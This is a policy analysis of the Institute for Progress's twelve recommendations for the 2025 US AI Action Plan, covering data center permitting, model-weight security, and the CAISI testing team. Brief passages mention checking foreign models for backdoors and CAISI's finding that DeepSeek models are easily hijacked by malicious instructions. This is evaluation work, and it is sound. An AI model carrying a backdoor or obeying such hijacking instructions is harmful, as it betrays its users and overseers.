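# The Institute for Progress's recommendations for the 2025 US AI Action Plan

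## The request, the Institute and how to judge its influence

The Institute for Progress (IFP, or simply the Institute) is a think tank in Washington that works on innovation policy. On 15 March 2025 it sent the White House twelve recommendations for an "AI Action Plan", in which the second Trump administration would set out its policy on artificial intelligence. The recommendations ranged from power plants and environmental permits to visas for researchers and export controls on chips. The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, and several of its measures resemble what the Institute had asked for. But the Institute was one of more than ten thousand respondents, many of whom wanted similar things, so we can't tell from the resemblance alone whether its response changed anything.

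### The order and the request for comments

President Trump started the process on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, by signing Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to submit a plan for doing so. He also told them to identify any actions taken under President Biden's October 2023 AI order that stood in the way of the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

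The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House staff that advises the president on science, then asked the public for ideas. Its notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), appeared on 6 February and gave respondents until 15 March. Responses could cover any AI topic in up to 15 pages, and OSTP encouraged respondents to suggest "concrete AI policy actions".

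Under the terms of the request, OSTP promised only to consider the comments, and every respondent had to agree that the government could reuse the text "without attribution". Officials could therefore copy a paragraph from a think tank's submission without crediting it, so the lack of a credit in the Action Plan is not evidence against influence.

### The Institute and its response

The response as filed, IFP (2025), is 14 pages long and carries the Institute's name but no individual author's. It refers readers to a separate comment on immigration by Matthias Oschinski and others. Most of the rest of the response falls under the Institute's emerging technology program, which Tim Fist directs. According to IFP's *Team* page, the organization also works on infrastructure, biotechnology, high-skilled immigration and metascience, the study of how to organize and fund research. Its staff publish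 papers, brief Congress and give federal agencies technical help.

The Institute's money comes from foundations. It names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation, and says that it takes nothing from corporations or foreign governments. Open Philanthropy has been a large backer from the start, recommending $2,215,000 when the think tank was new and later a further $9,341,660 over three years. Early donors also included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Institute for Progress*. On this account, no chipmaker or data center builder pays for the Institute's advice, but like any advocacy group it has an interest in looking effective to its funders.

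Much of the response rests on the argument that AI companies are racing each other, so a company that spends enough on security to keep out China's best state hackers risks falling behind. The Institute called this a market failure and proposed that the government correct it by offering companies fast permits and help with power supply in exchange for strict security, and looser export limits for chips that are harder to smuggle or misuse. The research proposals start from a similar complaint, that much more private money goes to new capabilities than to making models reliable and secure. The Institute was wary of general subsidies for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because users switch models easily and a public dataset also helps foreign developers. It preferred measures that would make American models more reliable or first in a new field.

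The table follows the numbering on IFP's website. The filed PDF starts the numbers afresh in each section.

| No. | What the Institute asked for | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Special Compute Zones, where AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts get fast federal permits in return for strong security | Federal government, under an "AI Infrastructure Czar" |
| 2 | Prize competitions for American open-source models | Federal agencies |
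| 3 | Free or subsidized hosting of US open-source models | National AI Research Resource, a shared computing program |
| 4 | A "grand challenge" for interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs | Defense agencies |
| 5 | Research, prizes and standards for secure AI hardware | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), a chip research consortium and the standards agency NIST |
| 6 | AI tools for formal verification, the mathematical proof that code is free of bugs | Defense Department, DARPA and National Science Foundation |
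| 7 | A pilot data center able to resist routine attacks by the most capable state hackers | Defense Department |
| 8 | A national security mission for the AI Safety Institute, NIST's model-testing team | Commerce Secretary or National Security Council |
| 9 | Twelve measures to attract and keep foreign AI talent | The administration, mainly through visa and green card rules |
| 10 | Conditional export controls, looser for chips that hinder smuggling or misuse | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office |
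| 11 | Export controls on chips well suited to running trained models, such as Nvidia's H20 | BIS |
| 12 | More money and staff for BIS | Congress |

### The Action Plan and its legal status

The three pillars of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) are accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The Wikipedia article *AI Action Plan* reports more than 90 policy actions. Some readers count more, presumably because many entries contain several tasks.

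None of these actions is law. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who led the drafting, described the plan as "more of a report" than an executive order in the Statecraft interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Trump signed three executive orders on the same day. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, these orders, unlike the plan, bind federal agencies within the limits of presidential power. One concerns "woke AI" in government, another speeds up federal permits for data centers, and the third promotes exports of American AI technology. The Institute had made a detailed proposal of the same general kind only on permitting. Its export recommendations dealt with controls on chips, not with promoting sales.

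Everything else depended on agencies choosing to act, as the legal researcher Bullock (2025) noted in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* on the day the plan was published. A year later, the Wilson Center, a Washington research center, audited the plan's implementation in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which divides the plan into 103 recommendations. As of 27 August 2026, it rated 7 as completed, 54 as partly implemented, 9 as in progress and 33 as not publicly verifiable.

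So about three in five items had at least a partial result that outsiders could check. But the bar was low, because the auditors counted an item as "completed" once an agency had finished a public administrative output. Most of the evidence consists of documents such as guidance, calls for information and funding notices. The auditors found far less evidence of power plants running or workers trained. Some of the work on the 33 unverifiable items may be secret, so they can't all be counted as failures. The audit also measures the administration against its own plan, not against what the Institute wanted.

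This report compares each of the Institute's recommendations with the Action Plan. A recommendation is *adopted* if the plan contains the measure the Institute proposed, *partly adopted* if the plan contains only the aim or a weaker form of the measure, and *absent* if it contains neither. For instance, a plan that called for quick permits but left out the security conditions would have partly adopted the first recommendation. These ratings don't cover what happened after the plan was published, since an adopted measure can go unimplemented for a year, and an agency or Congress can take up an absent one independently of the plan.

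### Why a match is weak evidence of influence

The Institute says on its website that it aims for "counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that would not have happened without it. This is the right standard, but a demanding one, because it requires some reason to think that officials would not have written the same thing anyway.

The most useful evidence on this point is a little awkward because it comes from the Institute itself. In April the White House (2025) published the comments. The official page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* the request, holds 10,068 of them, excluding duplicates and stray messages. The Institute then used an AI system to extract every recommendation from the whole collection and put the results in a searchable database, which it described on 29 April in IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Individuals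 sent 9,313 of the submissions. These were mostly very short and hostile, and about 95% of them concerned copyright. The Institute looked for policy ideas in the 721 submissions from organizations and found 4,784 recommendations, including 1,129 on infrastructure and 194 on export controls.

Some of the recurring requests closely resemble the Institute's own. On infrastructure, respondents wanted federal land for data centers, faster permits under the Defense Production Act, and more categorical exclusions, which exempt whole classes of action from detailed environmental review. On chips, they asked for a bigger budget for BIS, new controls on the H20, location features to expose smuggling, and conditional export controls. Others wanted a well-funded government team to test models, or immigration reform for AI talent. Some also proposed the trade at the center of the Institute's argument,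 tying security compliance to subsidized energy for data centers or to export licenses. The common requests only loosely resemble the Institute's proposals for open-source model prizes, formal verification work and a pilot data center, so a close match on one of these would be stronger evidence of its influence.

These figures need some caution. An AI system extracted the recommendations, and the Institute, an interested party, chose the categories. Its totals for individuals and organizations fall 34 short of the number of submissions, and 721 is also its figure for recommendations on security, which may be a coincidence or an error. It lists common themes without saying how many respondents supported each, and it counts its own response among the submissions. Even with these flaws, the figures show that the Institute was not alone in proposing faster permits or a larger BIS budget. Just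 Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Washington think tanks among the other respondents. Another respondent, the Institute for Security and Technology, said two days after the plan's release that it was "heartened" to find many of its points in the administration's recent AI orders (IST, 2025). Many other respondents could accurately say the same, so resemblance alone does not show that a response had influence.

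Stronger evidence of influence would be the government adopting a proposal that few others made. For example, the Institute suggested controlling data center chips whose built-in memory moves more than two terabytes of data per second. If that exact threshold appeared in a rule, coincidence would be unlikely. The same would be true if the government used the Institute's distinctive wording, which it was free to copy.

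The response can also have had little influence on measures that the government had already begun before March 2025. The Energy Department identified 16 possible federal sites for data centers in April 2025, as the Wilson Center notes. This was after the Institute had filed but three months before the Action Plan, so judging the Institute's influence on that policy would require examining the department's decision rather than the plan. The Institute also had other routes to officials. On 8 April Fist (2025) testified before a House committee at a hearing on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the Institute had already published its ideas on data centers at length. It could have influenced the administration even if no one at OSTP read the March filing.

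A drafter's testimony could settle some of this. Ball told Statecraft that OSTP, and for most of the process Ball personally, "held the pen". Agencies sent edits, some of them contradictory, and the person with the pen decided between them. In an August interview on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), Ball recalled receiving a great many messages from outsiders, including people from high school, and having twenty minutes or an hour to think about weighty questions. Ball described the work as finding a path that the different political coalitions could accept.

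This gives the Institute's case some plausibility. OSTP had perhaps 25 or 30 staff when Ball left, and people so short of time have good reason to borrow a proposal that arrives with the statutes already looked up. But it is an argument about opportunity. Ball's description of the drafting does not trace any passage to a particular public comment, and it makes the agencies and the coalitions look at least as important as the mailbox. Any later recollections will come from an employee of another respondent, since Ball announced a move to OpenAI, starting on 6 July 2026, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*

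Fist gave a first judgment of the plan for the Institute in an episode of *Scaling Laws* released on 24 July 2025 (Frazier, Egan and colleagues, 2025). The host, Kevin Frazier, compared the plan with Fist's earlier paper on Special Compute Zones and told him he was "clearly persuasive", but he based this only on the resemblance between the two. Fist liked the plan's "vibes", its attention to measuring what American and foreign models can do, and its support for new ways of funding science. But he called the permitting steps "pretty modest", with a moderate combined effect, and thought that only Congress could fix the underlying problem. He doubted that agencies would carry out specific items unless executive orders gave them mandatory tasks with deadlines. He also noted that the plan does not contain the word "immigration" and includes none of the Institute's proposals for making skilled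 immigration easier, which he attributed to the politics of the subject.

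## Choosing sites, granting permits and supplying power

The Institute had asked for much more than the Action Plan's permitting steps, which Fist called modest. Its first recommendation, Special Compute Zones for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, combined permitting with land, power supply and security. A cluster is a group of linked computers that can work on a single job, such as training a model. The White House partly adopted this recommendation, taking up several of the permitting ideas but leaving out the zones and the security conditions.

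### Expensive chips and slow power

The proposal comes from "Compute in America", the Institute's series of papers on how to build the largest AI data centers in the United States. A 5-gigawatt cluster running continuously would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about 1% of the US total of just over 4,000 terawatt-hours. According to the Institute, an average household uses about 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so one such cluster would use as much as 4 million homes. The cluster would be around 50 times larger than the biggest ones of early 2025.

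Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost. The Institute estimated that a data center built around Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. The power for each chip cost only $552 a year, about 5% of that. Since the chips lose value whether or not they are running, a company will pay a lot to get power early. The Institute therefore saw faster access to power as the most valuable thing the government could offer.

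Arnab Datta, a co-author of the series, thinks the main barrier is slow permitting rather than a lack of energy. Developers and agencies fear lawsuits, and in *Compute in America*, Datta (2025) gave the example of the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line, which took a decade to approve. The written proposals describe several barriers. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist reported that long waits to connect to the grid lead developers to withdraw more than 70% of the energy projects in the queue. New transmission lines take ten years on average, and transformers take one or two years to arrive. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Permitting reform can't speed up equipment manufacturing, so the Institute needed other tools as well.

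Much of the permitting delay stems from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major federal action", such as leasing public land or funding a power plant, before they approve it. The act is procedural, so an agency that finds serious harm can still approve the project. But opponents can sue, arguing that the study was inadequate, and the case can delay a project for years.

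### Five steps and the law behind them

As a first step, the Institute recommended appointing an "AI Infrastructure Czar" who knew both energy and the federal bureaucracy. This person would coordinate the Energy, Interior and Defense Departments under one plan and deal with the companies. The appointment would not require legislation, but the czar would gain no legal powers from it. Statutes give particular agencies the power to issue permits, so the czar could press them to hurry only as long as the president cared about the result.

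The second step was to choose the sites. The Institute favored federal land, where local governments have less control, and places with existing nuclear plants or retired coal plants, which already have grid connections. It pointed to two legal tools:

- Section 1706 of the Energy Policy Act lets the Energy Department lend money to upgrade or reuse old energy sites.
- Section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act lets the department buy, lease or even condemn land. The Institute for Progress acknowledged that any such acquisition must serve the purposes of that act, which mostly concern nuclear materials and facilities, so the department would struggle to justify taking land for a gas-powered data center.

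However, building energy projects on federal land automatically triggers a NEPA review, while a data center on private land with no federal money or permits may not need one. A company that moved to a zone could therefore avoid the county zoning board but spend years in federal review, so the zones made sense only if the government could also shorten that review.

The Institute proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defense, to get power equipment to data centers sooner. Under Title I, the president can require suppliers to fill certain orders before all others. The Institute wanted this priority for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear, and for parts such as the special steel in transformer cores. It could save a data center years of waiting. But it wouldn't increase the supply of turbines in the short run, so another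 customer, perhaps a utility replacing an old plant, would wait longer.

Title III allows loans and purchase commitments that expand production, and the president can use it "without regard to the limitations of existing law". The Institute suggested this clause might let agencies waive NEPA reviews for the most urgent projects, or even override state and local rules such as zoning. It admitted that this would break with current practice, since projects under the act had always gone through NEPA review and federal regulations required it. The argument may be right, but an agency that relied on it would invite the kind of lawsuit the zones were supposed to avoid.

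The Institute also listed narrower exceptions. In an emergency, an agency can agree on a substitute for the normal review with the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, as the Pentagon did in 1990 during the Gulf War. Agencies can keep environmental studies of classified projects from the public, and the defense secretary can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act by finding it necessary for national security. The Institute also cited the Supreme Court case *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* as a sign that courts may limit remedies for NEPA violations when national security is at stake.

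All of these fit a military base better than a commercial data center. It is hard to call a shortage an emergency when everyone expects it to last for years. Secrecy is also difficult once a developer has announced the site to investors. By July 2025 the White House also reported that it had reformed NEPA rules at almost every relevant agency, so the regulations that the Institute cited in March may no longer have been the right ones.

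The fourth step, categorical exclusions, was the safest legally. An exclusion can cut a review from months or years to weeks, and in fiscal year 2022 more than 99.5% of federal highway projects used one. A 2023 law lets agencies adopt each other's exclusions instead of writing their own. The Institute wanted exclusions for design work, site studies and buying materials, mainly so that the Energy Department could pay out its loans in stages. The developer of a small nuclear reactor might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on early work, but the department can't pay out its loan until the full NEPA review is complete, even for drawings. Exclusions are only for actions without significant environmental effects, though, and a power plant of several gigawatts clearly has them, so exclusions can speed up early work but not the approval of the plant itself.

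The loans mattered because the Institute didn't want to rely on gas alone. It thought gas turbines would have to supply much of the power in the near term, followed by small reactors and advanced geothermal plants. In its geothermal example, three wells produce 10 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts would take 1,500 wells. The oil and gas industry drills far more than that in each major shale region over five years. But advanced geothermal was unproven at large scale, and one of the leading pilots produced only 3.5 megawatts. Investors had similar doubts about reactors. When costs rose on a planned reactor project in Utah, its designer, NuScale, asked the local utilities to pay about 50% more per unit of power and to commit to buying 80% of the output instead of 26%. They refused, and the deal collapsed.

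### Speed in exchange for security

The fifth step was to make all this help conditional on security, to correct the market failure that the Institute saw in the AI race. No company wants to be the first to tighten security, even if they would all prefer an industry in which nobody's models get stolen. If every company had to meet the same security requirements to get a fast permit and early power, the careful ones would no longer fall behind. This would work as long as the help was worth more to a company than the security costs.

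IFP named four existing standards that the government could adapt for the most advanced sites:

- Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's strictest grade for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information.
- FedRAMP High, the baseline for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data.
- SP 800-171, NIST's rules for protecting sensitive unclassified information outside government systems.
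- FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for equipment that encrypts data.

The Institute did not think these were enough, because they were not written for AI data centers and even together leave gaps against the most sophisticated attackers. It wanted the government to help companies directly by advising on the design of buildings and networks, screening staff, checking supply chains and trying to break in to test their defenses. Intelligence agencies would do some of this work, since private companies generally lack the expertise to defend against top state hackers.

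The proposal was incomplete because it made the help depend on "adequate" security, which no standard yet defined. Officials would have had to either enforce standards that the Institute considered too weak or negotiate terms site by site with companies in a hurry.

The exchange also fails if every large project can get a faster permit without conditions, because a company then gains nothing by accepting strict security, and one that pays for it anyway is back at a disadvantage. Even a conditional offer would have influenced only companies that needed it. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were already in the United States in May 2025, without any Special Compute Zones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A company that can find private land and buy its own turbines could have ignored the program. The government probably has the most bargaining power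 over the very largest sites, which need more land and electricity than most places can offer. It could also attach security terms to loans, leases or its own contracts, so an unconditional permit policy doesn't rule out every version of the bargain.

### Biden's order and Trump's replacement

President Biden had already ordered a version of this exchange six days before leaving office, in Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, by the end of February 2025, and to lease them to companies that would have data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027. The leases were to include standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security that covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies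 also had to agree to let the AI Safety Institute evaluate models at the site, report their sources of investment and match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power.

The Institute thought Biden's order was a start but had three complaints. The order opened up federal land without a full plan for the permitting delays this would cause, or any answer to the turbine shortage. Its clean power rule excluded ordinary gas plants, which the Institute considered unavoidable in the short run. Its security requirements were too weak. The Institute wanted President Trump to issue a new order that addressed all three.

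The Action Plan dealt with some of this. It called for new categorical exclusions for data centers and for agencies to use each other's "where possible", much as the Institute had suggested. It also called for federal land for data centers and their power plants, quicker connections for reliable power sources, and support for geothermal, fission and fusion energy. Its main addition was wider use of FAST-41, which the Institute had not mentioned in its response. Under this process, created by a 2015 transport law, agencies agree on a full permitting timetable for a project and post it on a public website. This makes delays easier to see but does not guarantee the developer a permit.

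The Action Plan has no special zones, no infrastructure czar and no priority orders for turbines or transformers. The only security measure in its permitting section, whose title includes "Guaranteeing Security", is to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of data centers and the energy and telecom systems that support them. This could stop attackers from getting in through a Chinese-made component, but it does little to stop a hacker from stealing a model through the company's own network or an employee from copying it. Under another part of the plan, agencies are to work with AI developers on such threats, but a company can get its permit without taking part.

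On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A data center qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, compared with a threshold 50 times higher in the Institute's proposal. Projects can also qualify if they cost at least $500 million or protect national security. Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions from NEPA review that other agencies could use. He also directed the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and other financial support. Aid that covers less than half of a project's cost would normally not trigger a NEPA review, which goes further than the Institute's idea of paying loans in stages.

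The order also revoked Biden's. This resolved the Institute's complaint about clean power and part of its complaint about permits, but moved further from what it wanted on security. The order removed Biden's security terms for leases, which the Institute had called too weak, and set no general security standard for the companies that benefit. Individual leases can still include one. For instance, the order makes leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations", though this phrase seems to be more about protecting the base than the AI models.

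### Federal sites up to December 2026

The Department of Energy has made the most visible progress. In July 2025, it chose four of its 16 possible sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Officials said in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* that they might pick private partners by the end of the year. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reported that the department requested proposals for three of the sites in September. The department requested proposals for Paducah in November.

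The largest project is outside these four sites, at Portsmouth in Ohio, where the government used to enrich uranium. In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would develop a 10-gigawatt data center there. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), the company plans 10 gigawatts of new generation, including 9.2 gigawatts of gas, with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for the gas plants. SB Energy is also to invest $4.2 billion in transmission with the local utility. Portsmouth is the kind of place the Institute had in mind, a former nuclear site on federal land, and the data center would be twice the minimum size of a Special Compute Zone cluster. The announcement includes promises about electricity prices but no conditions on protecting AI models, though the lease may contain terms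 that the press release leaves out.

Portsmouth was also the first project in its sector to enter FAST-41, on 16 June 2026, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). This was almost eleven months after Trump's order and three months after the groundbreaking ceremony, so FAST-41 may speed up the project but probably wasn't the reason it began.

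The other sites are smaller and further behind. Paducah got its developers in July 2026, for a 1.8-gigawatt campus with 2 gigawatts of new gas power and large batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the expected completion date. At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons complex, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center powered first by gas and later by nuclear energy, but stressed that this was not a final award (NNSA, 2026).

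These projects have not yet delivered their first large blocks of power. Early filings for Portsmouth cover a first phase of 800 megawatts, or 8% of the planned total, and set a target of 2028 for operation, according to Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank’s 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure*. The government has shown that it can find land and partners for a very large cluster without creating a formal zone, but it's too early to tell whether it can get such a cluster built faster than a company could on its own.

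### Local opposition and the case against fast permits

People who live near new power lines and plants often oppose them because they fear pollution or lower property values. Biden's order partly addressed these concerns by favoring sites away from areas with persistently bad air or above-average cancer risk from air pollution. Trump's order has no such preference. Critics of fast permitting see environmental review as one of the few chances residents have to learn how a project would affect them and object before construction starts.

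The Institute replies that NEPA only governs procedure. A project with a categorical exclusion must still obey the Clean Water Act and other environmental laws, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still regulates reactors. This is a good defense of exclusions for design work and site studies, but not of the Institute's more aggressive proposals. An exemption from the Endangered Species Act removes a substantive protection, and the Institute recommended the secrecy rules partly because opponents would find it harder to sue over a review they couldn't read.

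Using gas intensifies the dispute. The gas plants planned at Portsmouth would emit about 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they ran constantly and emitted a typical 0.37 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The Institute itself warned that such plants could become a bad investment, since they may take close to 20 years to pay off, while the chips they power last about four. A company could move its next generation of chips to a site with cheaper power and leave the gas plant without its main customer. The administration has responded to worries about cost with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which developers promise to pay for the power infrastructure they need.

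Using federal land hasn't removed local and state control. The Portsmouth campus includes private land next to the federal site, and Kentucky's Public Service Commission must approve the power contract at Paducah.

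## Securing AI systems, testing them and finding the people

Special Compute Zones would have rewarded private companies for protecting their models, but the Institute also wanted the government to do some of that work itself. The Action Plan matched the recommendation on testing more closely than any of the others numbered 2 to 9.

### The pilot data center

The Institute took its security target, Security Level 4 (SL-4), from RAND, a research organization that has graded how well AI developers protect their model weights. A developer at SL-4 can withstand routine attacks by hackers working for the most capable states. RAND's scale has one higher level, for operations that those states make a top priority. In March 2025 the Institute wrote that no AI training data center had reached SL-4, though it thought one probably could within a few years.

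The data centers that the government uses for classified work have tight access controls but lack the speed and scale that advanced AI needs. Commercial AI data centers are fast and large enough, but competition leads their builders to put performance ahead of security. So the Institute wanted the Defense Department to build and run a pilot SL-4 cluster. The department could test access controls and monitoring there, have friendly hackers attack the site, and work out practices for others to copy. It would also use the cluster to develop military AI applications.

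Some of the lessons might not carry over to commercial developers, which have to let millions of customers send requests to their models, while the Defense Department can restrict a cluster to people with security clearances. But a pilot would at least show what SL-4 costs and how much it slows down training, which a company would want to know before committing to it.

The Action Plan partly adopted this recommendation. The White House wanted data centers for military and intelligence work to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which sounds more demanding than SL-4. But it proposed only new technical standards for such data centers and wider use of classified computing for AI, not a pilot.

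In July 2026, NIST published some groundwork for the standards in a draft titled *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239). Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compared AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and listed the main threats. For example, each server has a small management processor that lets administrators restart or repair the server remotely. The processor runs independently of the operating system, so an attacker who controls it can get around many of the server's defenses. Guo and Tomlinson also noted that a high-security site can limit how fast data flows in and out. This would slow the theft of a large model's weights, which fill very large files.

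The law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as implementing the Action Plan's call for standards, which overstates what the draft does. Guo and Tomlinson present their analysis as preparation for later guidelines. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to other work, though an attacker can get in through any of these. NIST's guidance is also voluntary for private companies, and it doesn't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve it. The operators of the military and intelligence data centers in this part of the Action Plan could therefore ignore the resulting guidelines.

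President Trump moved closer to the pilot in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave his science adviser and budget director until early September to draw up a computing roadmap for the security agencies. The roadmap should include "commissioning of advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements". These facilities are still only planned, and they depend on funding from Congress. The public text doesn't specify a security level, although a classified annex may.

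In the same memorandum, Trump told the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet employees, stage mock attacks and do joint research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". The Institute had proposed very similar direct help for companies in its zones. But since fast permits come without security conditions, the partnerships will mostly reach companies that already want help.

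### Tamper-resistant hardware

The Institute considered leading AI chips very vulnerable to physical attack. An attacker with physical access to a chip can open it up, or work out secrets from the electromagnetic signals it gives off. Nvidia's latest chips offered confidential computing, which protects data and model weights even while the chip is using them. In March 2025 the technology worked for a rack of servers but was not yet robust enough for an entire cluster.

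The Institute wanted DARPA or the Microelectronics Commons, a Pentagon program for chip development, to offer a prize for better enclosures. These would resist tampering or respond to it, perhaps by erasing the chip's secret keys, without slowing the chip much. It also wanted the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a publicly subsidized research consortium, to get its members to agree on solutions and share intellectual property. NIST would collect existing hardware standards and fill the gaps.

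Chip buyers have little reason to pay for armored cases themselves. A company that keeps its chips in its own guarded building gains only a little from one and may lose some performance. The government gains more, because the cases would also make it harder for smugglers to disable security features on exported chips.

The recommendation barely counts as partly adopted. The Action Plan's standards for data centers could cover hardware, which would overlap with the work the Institute proposed for NIST, but the plan has no prize for enclosures and no role for the consortium.

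### A national security mission for the testing team

Officials need to know what new models can do, but the companies that build them hold most of the relevant information. Those companies have no duty to study Chinese models for the government, or to work out what their own models mean for American defense. The Institute wanted a team of officials who could examine a model, including its weights and code, before its release and ask experts on cyber, biological and chemical weapons what the results implied.

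The Institute thought the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST was the natural place for this work. AISI already had a strong technical team and the trust of companies, and NIST could hire flexibly and pay well by government standards. But NIST's mission isn't focused on national security, and the Institute expected AISI to drift toward writing general guidelines unless the White House asked for something else. It proposed that the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Council give AISI three duties and have it report directly to national security decision-makers.

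| Duty the Institute proposed | Closest task in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Assess American and adversary models from technical information, such as unreleased weights and foreign chip specifications | Evaluate frontier models with their developers, and compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems |
| Predict the effects on national security and report to decision-makers on demand | Evaluate the risks from cyberattacks and weapons, and help other agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects |
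| Advise on policy, such as the technical limits in export controls | None |

The plan gives these tasks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for AISI. It also asks CAISI to check foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave under certain conditions. The plan adopts the recommendation except for the policy advice and the direct reporting line.

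The decision predates the Action Plan, however. AISI narrowly avoided major cuts in early 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI in June, seven weeks before the plan. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of AISI's core mission under a new name, in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. If the Institute's response had any effect, it may have been to help save the team when its future was uncertain. Companies and other think tanks also wanted to keep it.

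### Testing models before release

CAISI did the work on Chinese models that the plan described, publishing an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It found them weaker than leading American models and much easier to hijack with malicious instructions.

American models are a more sensitive subject. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models (Fudan University, 2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the framework is to give the government access up to 30 days before a model's release. The Institute wanted this early access, but CAISI is only one of several bodies involved. Republican senator Ted Budd noted in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the order instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's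 cybersecurity agency.

Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd asked them to let it resume. In November the Associated Press was still reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That claim seems too broad, because NIST lists several new drafts of guidance from the center and an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. If the center can publish on Chinese models but not American ones, the public will get a one-sided picture of which models are dangerous.

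The framework is also secret. Officials finished it in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't judge how much of the testing CAISI does. CAISI says in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks. That longer name dates from autumn 2026, after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI.

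Agencies other than CAISI mostly handle classified testing. In NSPM-11, Trump told the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard test methods for AI in national security. He didn't mention CAISI, and the Commerce Secretary isn't among the memorandum's fifteen addressees. The Institute had wanted one team to combine secret intelligence with technical skill, but the government seems to have divided the job.

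CAISI would struggle to do all of this work anyway. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In April 2026 officials hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

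Congress may help. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on how many critical technical experts the center can hire. An authorization only sets a ceiling, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

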